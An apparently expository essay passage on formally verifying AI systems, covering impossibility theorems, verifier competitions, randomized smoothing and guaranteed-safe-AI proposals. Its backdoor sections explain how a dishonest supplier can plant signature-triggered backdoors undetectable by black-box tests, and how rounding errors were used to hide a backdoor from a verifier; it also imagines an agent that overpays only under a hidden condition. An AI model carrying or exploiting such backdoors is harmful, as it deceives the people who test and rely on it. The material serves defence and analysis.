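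The assumption is hard to defend if alignment concerns what a system does. If two refund agents send the same instructions in response to every possible message, one will never overpay a customer whom the other would not. Distribution shift can't make them behave differently, because it only changes which messages arrive. Agarwal cites game-playing agents that learned to run to the end of a level, where the coin had always been during training, instead of learning to fetch the coin. These agents behaved like coin-seekers in training but differently once the coin moved, so their outputs did not match a coin-seeker's on every input. Most of the paper's other evidence for the assumption has the same problem.

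Two networks with identical outputs can differ in alignment if internals matter in themselves, for example if a system with a harmful goal counts as misaligned even when it never acts on that goal. Internal differences can also matter if someone will change the network later. In many networks, multiplying the weights into a neuron by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but further training can then affect the two versions differently. In either case, a sound procedure could inspect the internals and give the networks different verdicts, since soundness as Agarwal defines it only forbids certifying a misaligned network. The formal theorem also requires alignment to be semantic and to differ between networks that compute the same function, but no property can meet both conditions.

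Agarwal's remaining argument is that a fast procedure can examine only finitely many outputs, and two networks can agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. This is correct for tests, and Arvan relied on the same underdetermination. But a procedure that reads the weights isn't limited to sampled outputs. If all the weights leading to a network's output are zero, the procedure can check them quickly and establish what the network does on infinitely many inputs.

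### Incompleteness from Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the digits themselves. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) encodes an input, the AI system's output and a safety policy as one string x, and uses P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. The verifier is a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can list. It is sound if everything it proves is true.

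Hasan assumes that, for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m are compliant. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have complexity below m − d, because there are fewer than 2^(m−d) programs shorter than m − d bits. At least one compliant string of each such length therefore has complexity of at least m − d, so compliant strings can be arbitrarily complex.

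The main theorem is that, once n is large enough, a sound verifier cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If it could, a short program could list the verifier's proofs, stop at the first one of this form and output its x. The program needs a fixed amount of text for the verifier and the search, plus the digits of n, which take about 20 bits when n is a million. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a string that the verifier proved needs a program longer than n bits, which contradicts the verifier's soundness. Gregory Chaitin used the same argument in 1974 to show that any formal system can prove that a string's complexity exceeds n only for n up to some limit.

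Hasan's theorem rules out proving both that a string complies with a policy and that its complexity exceeds a given threshold. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant string above that threshold, but this doesn't follow, because a safety verifier doesn't have to prove that a string is complex. Suppose an order record lists a price of $100, a single refund of $60 and a million random digits of irrelevant notes. The record is extremely complex, but comparing 60 with 100 proves that it complies with a rule that refunds can't exceed the price. More generally, if an algorithm can check a policy on each record, running it on a compliant record proves that the record complies. Hasan's recommendation that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output also depends on such proofs existing.

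### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that limiting a system to finite memory does not, in general, avoid Rice's theorem. The argument uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot about first-order sentences, which describe objects and relations with words such as "every", "some" and "not", as in "every refund belongs to some order". A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a shop's database on one day. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all and only the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

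The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M as a finite table, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. The sentence fixes the starting contents, requires each row to follow from the previous one by M's rules, and requires M to stop in some row. Such a table exists exactly if M stops, so the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure exactly if M runs forever. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually identify every program that runs forever. Running programs identifies the ones that stop, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

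Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether any one finite configuration is safe, although it may take impossibly long. The argument depends on requiring one method that works for every safety sentence and across all finite configurations. A shop runs particular software and cares about a particular sentence, which can be true in every finite structure and still have a short proof. For example, the proof that recorded refunds never exceed the recorded price holds for any number of orders and refunds.

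Gumbau Mezquita thinks a general AI system needs the wider guarantee because it may rewrite itself into any configuration. The paper applies Rice's theorem again to show that, for certain methods of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next change will preserve its safety status. It then concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow, because a system can keep changing in ways that provably preserve the safety property. If the refund agent could rewrite its greetings and reasoning but not the program that caps refunds, the proof about the cap would still hold even if the agent's behaviour never settled.

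### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

These results all concern verifiers that must handle every program. A result from cryptography is more worrying for a buyer because it concerns a single model from a dishonest supplier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by slightly altering the application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

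The construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but forging one without the key would take an infeasible amount of computing. The company adds a check to an ordinary classifier that reverses the answer if certain digits of the application form a valid signature. The two classifiers agree on every other application. A tester without the key who found an application on which they differ would have forged a signature, so finding such an application is infeasible if forgery is, however the tester chooses the inputs.

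The theorem thus depends on the assumption that secure signatures exist. Nobody has proved this, but much of internet security relies on it. The theorem covers black-box tests, in which the tester submits inputs and sees only outputs. Someone who read the classifier's code might notice the signature check. For two simple kinds of classifier, however, Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under further assumptions about hard mathematical problems, that no efficient procedure can tell a backdoored classifier from an honest one, even given the weights and training data. In these cases, the company trains the classifier as agreed and tampers only with the random numbers that the training uses. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that later researchers extended such backdoors to a class of neural networks and language models, but with constructions that remain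 far from practical.

This also limits efficient proof methods. Suppose that an honest training method produces classifiers that small changes to an application can't fool, but that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in them. A sound verifier must refuse to certify the backdoored classifiers. If it regularly certified the honest ones, its verdicts would distinguish the two, so it must nearly always refuse to certify both. The bank's best response is to insist on a different training method that provides a checkable proof of robustness with each classifier, since a backdoored classifier can't have a valid proof.

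An attacker who can influence only the labels of training examples has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a preprint, Kaneko (2026) shows that a training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is also a method for learning that rule. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to recover the rule. However, examples of the triggers may be difficult to obtain, and the result doesn't cover the signature backdoor, which isn't installed through labels.

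### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes backdoors without detecting them, and compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without locating them. The paper starts with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right for about 61 per cent of the choices of u. Repeating this with many values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program is always wrong when asked for x + y directly.

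The defence against backdoors works similarly. An attacker can corrupt a model's answer on a chosen input, but an accurate model can't be wrong on many typical inputs. If the correct answers follow a nearly linear formula, the defender can query the model at two random points on a line through the suspicious input and work out the answer from the results. The points have to follow the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so that the attacker can't have corrupted most of them. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables, whereas the number of examples needed to learn the formula from scratch does. The researchers have similar methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different version of the problem and also finds a class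 of decision trees for which defence is faster than learning.

The linear method requires the model to be very accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check by sampling. It also makes a more demanding assumption, that the correct answers have the required mathematical form. Goldwasser and colleagues make no security assumption about the model, but their guarantee does not hold if this assumption about the world is false. The assumption may be reasonable for some prediction tasks, but nobody has shown that the correct replies to customers' messages have any such form.

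### What the theorems rule out and permit

The theorems show that no algorithm can give a correct verdict on the behaviour of every program. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient black-box test can expose every backdoor a supplier could plant. And no verifier with fixed, consistent axioms can certify every safe program. For example, a refund agent might search for a contradiction in its verifier's axioms when idle, and overpay only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the agent is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the verifier can't prove it. A verifier with stronger axioms could, but it would fail on a similar agent that searched those axioms instead.

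So every verifier fails on some program, but it doesn't follow that there is a single program on which every verifier fails. The shop can reject the contradiction-hunting agent and any other agent that its verifier can't certify. It can choose software designed for proof and claim only a property that can be proved about that software. A proof that a separate program caps refunds holds even if the language model contains a backdoor, provided that every payment passes through that program and the four facts about records and payments are true. A guarantee about the language model itself requires a proof about the particular network the shop uses.

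## Proofs about neural networks

Researchers have built tools that prove facts about one trained network at a time. A neural network can be treated as a long formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Once training has fixed the weights, any precise claim about how the outputs depend on the inputs is a mathematical statement that might be provable.

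### Bounding and splitting

Such a claim consists of an input region and an output condition. The input region is the set of inputs the claim covers, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness step per pixel. The output condition is what must be true for all of those inputs, such as that the score for "stop sign" exceeds every other score.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove the claim by searching for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. It writes each neuron's sum as an equation, and each ReLU with input z and output h as the constraint that either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. If no input in the region can satisfy these constraints and break the condition, the claim is true for every input in the region, including those nobody has tried.

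Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The input region is all x from −1 to 1, and the claim is that y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from the bounds on its inputs. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove the claim because it adds the highest values of the two neurons, although no single x produces both.

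A proof based on a loose bound is still valid, although the bound may be too loose to prove some true claims. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the calculated range contains every output the network can produce, so if the whole range meets the condition, the network does too.

Splitting the region at x = 0 tightens the bound. For x from −1 to 0, ReLU(x) is always 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(−x) is always 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. The two halves cover the whole region, so these bounds prove the claim.

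Linear relaxation gets the same bound without splitting, by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two upper bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This works because the lines reflect how one neuron's output falls as the other's rises. In general, if a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l).

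In deep networks, the errors from each layer feed into the next, so even linear bounds can become too loose. Verifiers therefore combine these bounds with splitting, a method called branch-and-bound. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole region. If that doesn't prove the claim, it divides the problem in two and tries again on each part. It drops a part once a bound proves the claim there, and stops if it finds a counterexample.

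The verifier can split the range of an input, as above, or split on whether a neuron's total is positive or negative. A neuron whose total keeps the same sign for every input in a part is stable and needs no approximation, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) notes. Once every neuron is stable, the network is a linear formula on that part, so the verifier can calculate the bound exactly.

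The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is written. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) equals y for every x from −1 to 1, but interval bounds immediately show that it is at most 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a general result of this kind, in which interval bounds are sufficient for a slightly different network, but building that network would probably take exponential effort.

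At x = 1.6, the original network outputs 1.6, which is above the limit. The theorem is still true, because it covers only inputs from −1 to 1. But the proof doesn't show that inputs will stay in that range, and a faulty sensor might well send 1.6. The rewritten network outputs 1 at x = 1.6 and can't exceed 1 for any x, because it subtracts a ReLU, which is never negative, from 1. So a designer can sometimes build a limit into the network instead of proving it afterwards for a limited range of inputs.

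### The worst case

Every unstable neuron can double the number of parts to check, so a network with 300 unstable neurons might have up to 2³⁰⁰ parts. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, a result that Agarwal's trilemma relies on. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network, but finding one can be very hard.

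A neural network can encode a logic puzzle with many conditions such as "a or b or not c", where 1 means true and 0 means false. The neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 0 if this condition is met and 1 if it isn't, so adding up one such neuron for each condition gives 0 exactly when all of them are met. To rule out fractional inputs, the network can also add up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over every input x, since this is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether both totals can be 0 at the same time would quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows how to do that.

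This result is about the hardest networks, and real ones are often easier. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case, have 300 neurons each and advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. The first attempts to verify claims about them took from seconds to days per claim, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 claims within 116 seconds each. For large networks, however, people usually settle for a verifier that is sound but may fail to prove a true claim, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains.

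### What current tools can prove

In the annual competition VNN-COMP, the organisers run each team's verifier on the same claims, with a time limit for each claim. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, and the 2026 competition ranked thirteen. The winner both times was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound.

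In 2026, the tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 and found counterexamples to 1,182, so more than a third of the claims it solved were false. The solved share therefore measures the tool's performance, not the networks' safety. It also doesn't estimate how the tool would perform on networks in general, because the competing teams voted on which benchmarks to include, and nearly a third of the claims concern two tiny sentence classifiers.

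The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks. Parameters are the numbers that training sets, mostly weights.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
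| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in the table was fully solved and one of the smallest was not, so size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. Vision transformers use the same kind of architecture as language models and have more complicated non-linear steps than ReLU. The benchmark also excludes claims that a simple method could prove.

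The size of the input region matters at least as much. Some of the VGG-16 claims cover changes to only a single pixel. Another benchmark tests whether a robot's image classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 claims, but the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One of the competition's networks was trained to keep the same answer when an image's colour values change by up to 8 steps out of 255. It classified about 57 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but the verifier could prove it correct under all such changes for only 35 per cent. Across this network and five similar ones, 2,994 of 60,000 claims were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

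### Wrong answers from verifiers

A proof found by software is only as reliable as the software. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools lost points in the main track for wrong answers. Not all of these were false proofs, because an answer also counted as wrong if the tool reported a counterexample but failed to supply a valid one. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 wrong answers, which its developer partly blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one.

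A false proof can easily go unnoticed, because in most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers in advance and the organisers rely on another tool to find a counterexample. Two benchmarks are exceptions. One encodes logic puzzles with known solutions as networks, much as described above, and the other includes counterexamples hidden from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on the benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

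The vision transformer benchmark lacked such a check. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers had removed nearly every claim for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably also have scored 100 per cent. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT may have proved all 200 claims, but its result needs independent confirmation because it was penalised on seven of the eight false claims in another benchmark.

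Some entrants don't aim for proof. SobolBox samples inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs, and if it finds no violation, it may report that the claim holds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition still awards them full points unless someone shows they are wrong.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties for wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months, using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to write the software. The competition gives some reason to trust Vibecheck's proofs, but it is a bounded test and shows only that the tool answered correctly on the claims tried. It would be better for each verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check, which the organisers hope to require eventually.

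### Transformers and language models

The results for language models are much more limited than those for image classifiers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates bounds for BERT-tiny, a sentence classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million. For GPT-2, the bounds are meant to prove that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. At the largest change reported, 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. Each proof covers one token after one text, whereas a typical answer has hundreds.

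The method also relies on a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, the certified share was 54 per cent, but at smaller changes, an attack changed the model's choice on two certified samples. Raising the multiplier to 2.0 removed both failures, and the researchers found no others in 450 checks. This is good evidence that 2.0 is large enough for similar samples, but the certificate depends on that inductive assumption, so it is not a deductive guarantee.

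*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model to make proofs easier. The researchers took a GPT-2-sized model and replaced one small mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program. They then proved several properties of the resulting circuit for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, including that it behaves as intended. They state that these proofs do not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

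A third approach is to verify the guardrail, a separate classifier that screens prompts for harmful requests. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examines guardrails based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. It finds regions where the guardrails fail despite having done well in ordinary tests. The method finds these regions without constructing a harmful prompt, which makes it efficient but leaves open whether any real prompt falls inside them.

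The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the distribution of harmful prompts and calculated that the GPT-2 guardrail would catch 90 per cent of it, the Llama guardrail 80 per cent and the BERT guardrail 55 per cent. A more cautious threshold raised BERT's figure to 100 per cent, but such a change may well make a guardrail reject more harmless prompts. The 100 per cent also applies only to the fitted model of harmful prompts, not to everything people might type.

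### Certificates with a stated confidence

Randomized smoothing avoids most of the difficulty of analysing a large network by using only the network's outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It turns an ordinary classifier into a smoothed one, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

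Suppose the noise on each input value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the ordinary classifier says "cat" for a proportion p of all possible noisy copies. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it and mostly overlaps the old one, so the proportion can't fall very far. In the worst case, the copies classified as "cat" all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that "cat" stays the most common answer for any alteration smaller than

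R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a proportion p of a normal distribution lies. The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from a sample. If the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "cat", the tester can state with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.25, this gives R ≈ 0.62. On a greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to this distance couldn't turn even one black pixel white.

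The theorem is deductive, but the certificate may be wrong because the sample may be unrepresentative. The method limits the chance of this to 0.1 per cent for each image, so 1,000 images should produce at most about one wrong certificate on average. The assumption of random sampling is easier to justify here than for the refund agent's practice conversations, because the tester generates the noise and doesn't have to predict what customers will do. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The ordinary classifier may still misclassify the original image or a slightly altered one.

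### Closeness and meaning

Most of these claims assume that numerically close inputs should get the same answer. This is a stand-in for what people want, which is for inputs with the same meaning to get the same answer. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left may change thousands of values considerably without changing what it shows, so a proof about small changes to each pixel may not cover it. A small change can also change the meaning, as with "refund this order" and "don't refund this order", which differ by one word.

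The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP were designed to deal with this problem. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other is for medical questions. The designers made variants of a sentence by misspelling it, changing some of its words and having a language model paraphrase it. They converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, treated each list as a point, and took the smallest box containing all the points. The claim to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

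This approach captures meaning better than a limit on each pixel does, but it adds assumptions. The language model's paraphrases have to preserve the meaning, and other paraphrases may fall outside the box. The box may contain points that represent a sentence with a different meaning, or no sentence at all. A counterexample at such a point wouldn't be a real failure, so some of the 662 refuted claims may be less worrying than they look. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger network that converts sentences into numbers.

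### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Consider this small network, with x between 0 and 1:

w = x − (ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216)

In exact arithmetic, w is always 0, so a verifier can prove that w ≤ 0.5. But the standard 32-bit floating-point format can't represent 16,777,217, so at x = 1 the sum inside the ReLU rounds to 16,777,216. The bracket then comes to 0 and the computer outputs w = 1, which violates the bound proved for the formula.

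Rounding errors can also make verifiers wrong about realistic networks. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for inputs where rounding errors would matter in trained image classifiers. They found images that changed the classifier's answer even though a verifier had proved that no such images existed. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed a network that exploited a verifier's rounding errors to hide a backdoor from it. Small random changes to the network's weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected others to be possible.

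Rounding also makes it hard to judge the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the input to lie exactly in the region and ran every counterexample in a fixed software environment. A tool whose counterexample worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output still got its points, but the counterexample didn't count against tools that had proved the claim. Ladner and colleagues concede that the fixed environment also rounds, so borderline cases could have different results on another computer.

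A verifier can account for rounding by widening its bounds to cover every possible rounding error. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the proof must still match the arithmetic the deployed system uses. Developers often compress a network by storing its weights with fewer digits, and a proof about the original network doesn't cover the compressed one unless someone bounds the difference between them.

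### Why nobody can write "harmless answer" as an output condition

An output condition must be a precise statement about the numbers a network produces. Such a statement is straightforward to write for a collision-avoidance network, which outputs a score for each possible turn. A language model outputs a score for each possible next token, and its answer consists of many tokens chosen using these scores. Whether the answer is harmless depends on what it means, who reads it and what they do with it. A sentence about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed could serve as a warning or as instructions for making the gas.

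A list of forbidden phrases would be precise, but it would miss paraphrases and forbid some harmless answers. Another option is to train a second network to score answers for harm and require the score to stay below some limit. In a similar VNN-COMP benchmark, one network generates images of a car at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the claim to prove is that the estimate stays close to the request. Even with a proof, the car could look nearer or further away than requested to a person if the second network is wrong. A learned harm score would have the same weakness, and an attacker could look for harmful answers that it scores as safe.

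*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) treats missing specifications as a general problem with machine learning. People use machine learning for tasks they can't program directly, often because they can't state the rules, so the training data has to serve as the specification. The paper concludes that developers should aim for statistical guarantees instead. Agarwal goes further and argues that no formal definition of aligned behaviour will ever exist, because human values can't be completely formalised. This is plausible for "harmless", but the argument rests on how complicated human values are and isn't a proof. It also doesn't rule out precise conditions for narrower requirements.

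The refund agent's owners already have such a requirement, the cap on total refunds. A proof that the language model itself obeys the cap would need an input region containing every message a customer might send, and it would have to cover every token the model writes before a refund instruction. This is a far larger task than certifying one next token of GPT-2 for slight changes to one text, so the separate program that caps refunds remains the better target for a proof.

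## Proofs about a whole AI system and its surroundings

A proof about the program that caps refunds is mathematical, but the program runs on a physical computer and sends instructions to a payment service. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers argued about whether a proof can establish anything about a physical machine. The debate has resumed with proposals to prove that whole AI systems are safe in their surroundings.

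### The dispute over program verification

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people would never trust proofs about programs the way mathematicians trust theorems. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it and use the result in their own work. A proof that a large program meets its specification is long and dull, and hardly anyone would read it. This objection is about how people come to trust proofs, not about logic, and it has been partly met because a small program can now check every step of a proof that no human reads. People still have to read the specification.

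The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in 1988, accusing the supporters of program verification of a "category error". An abstract program is a mathematical object, so people can prove things about it. The same program in a computer's memory is part of a physical process, and only observation can show how that process behaves. Fetzer concluded that proof can't guarantee what a running program will do.

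In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson replies that theorems about the physical world are always theorems about models of it. Newton proved results about idealised planets, and astronomers checked separately that real planets matched them. Programmers also work with a model of their machine, which usually leaves out faulty compilers, overheating and melted components. Someone has to deal with each omission, but not necessarily by proof. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument refutes only the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary.

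Fetzer was right that a proof alone gives no deductive guarantee about a physical machine. The guarantee also requires that the machine behave as the model describes, which is an inductive assumption. The proof is still useful. If the machine matches the model and the model meets the specification, then the machine meets the specification. The proof establishes that the model meets the specification, and engineers then need evidence that the machine matches the model.

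A year after Fetzer's critique, Avra Cohn published one that Paulson finds much more convincing. She objected to claims that exaggerated how much people had verified. Every model simplifies, and because proofs take a lot of effort, engineers sometimes just assume that the less critical functions work.

The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware), still test it for such reasons. They told Paulson that they test code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations that the proof leaves out, running speed, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test whether verified functions do what people expected. But Paulson doesn't think testing could replace the proof, because a computer system, unlike a car, can work well in ordinary use and still fail disastrously under one rare, specific condition.

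### World model, safety specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose including an AI system's surroundings in the proof. They argue that AI in critical uses should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power stations, and that testing alone can't show that a system meets them. One of their precedents is bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

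A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense has three components besides the AI itself:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The safety specification describes outcomes, so it is closer to what Jackson calls a requirement than to a rule for the software. The approach therefore needs a world model. Without one, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, as the tools for neural networks do. But harm happens after the output, when someone acts on the advice or the bank pays out the money.

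The world model only has to describe what matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that instead of predicting what people will do, the model can list a set of possible human behaviours, and the verifier must then prove safety for each one. For the refund agent, the set could contain every message a customer might type, so the model would need no theory of how customers behave.

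Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from black-box simulators that learn from data, through models that human experts have fully audited, to models derived from the laws of physics. The highest level uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from human judges' intuitions to a complete statement of everything people want. A hand-written rule for one limited property, such as the refund cap, is at level 3 of 7.

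The guarantee can also be weaker than a proof that the system never violates the specification. It can be a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that converges on the right answer with more computation. Such an estimate may still be badly wrong when someone has to decide whether to use the system, so Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee requires at least a formula for how much of the system's behaviour the verifier has yet to cover. "Verification" often means less than this. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for AI safety, defines it broadly enough to include qualitative justifications.

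A short calculation shows how doubts about the world model weaken a proof. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a system is provably safe relative to the model for n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that it is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001, this is about 0.90 for 1,000 steps but only 0.37 for 10,000. The formula is correct if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps could occur in different runs, so the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε, which is 0.90 for 1,000 steps and zero for 10,000.

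The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world. An estimate based on ordinary operation may be too low for an AI system that searches for effective plans, because the search may lead it to the unusual situations where the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar danger in using a measurable proxy for harm, which may stop matching people's judgements once a system optimises for the proxy.

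### Objections and replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software testing library Hypothesis, criticises several hopes for proof in AI safety, though he supports formal verification as one method among several. He argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs which treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. This is a strong objection to proofs about a network's weights, but a guaranteed safe system doesn't always need such proofs, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect, regardless of how the network produced it.

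Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the world model is harder to answer. He says the whole approach has "just moved [the problem] around a bit". Someone who doubts that an AI system is safe must now accept that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

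Other critics make an objection like Fetzer's and add that cars and drones don't come with proofs that they will never crash. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because a prediction also needs data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this in a footnote, where they say that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. A buyer also has to know that the proof describes the machine they bought, not a similar one with a different chip or a hidden extra program.

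Much of the argument has been about machines that make DNA to order. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring proof that these machines' products are safe. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Defenders reply that critics are exaggerating the idea, and that the aim is a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens.

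Dalrymple and colleagues suggest both. They list the machine that can't make certain pathogens among the easier early projects. They also sketch an AI system that would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is very strong against this second system, but it doesn't apply to a machine that compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences, because that requires no model of the body. A customer could still get around the list by ordering a forbidden sequence in several pieces and joining them later, just as two $60 refunds for a $100 purchase can each pass a check against the price.

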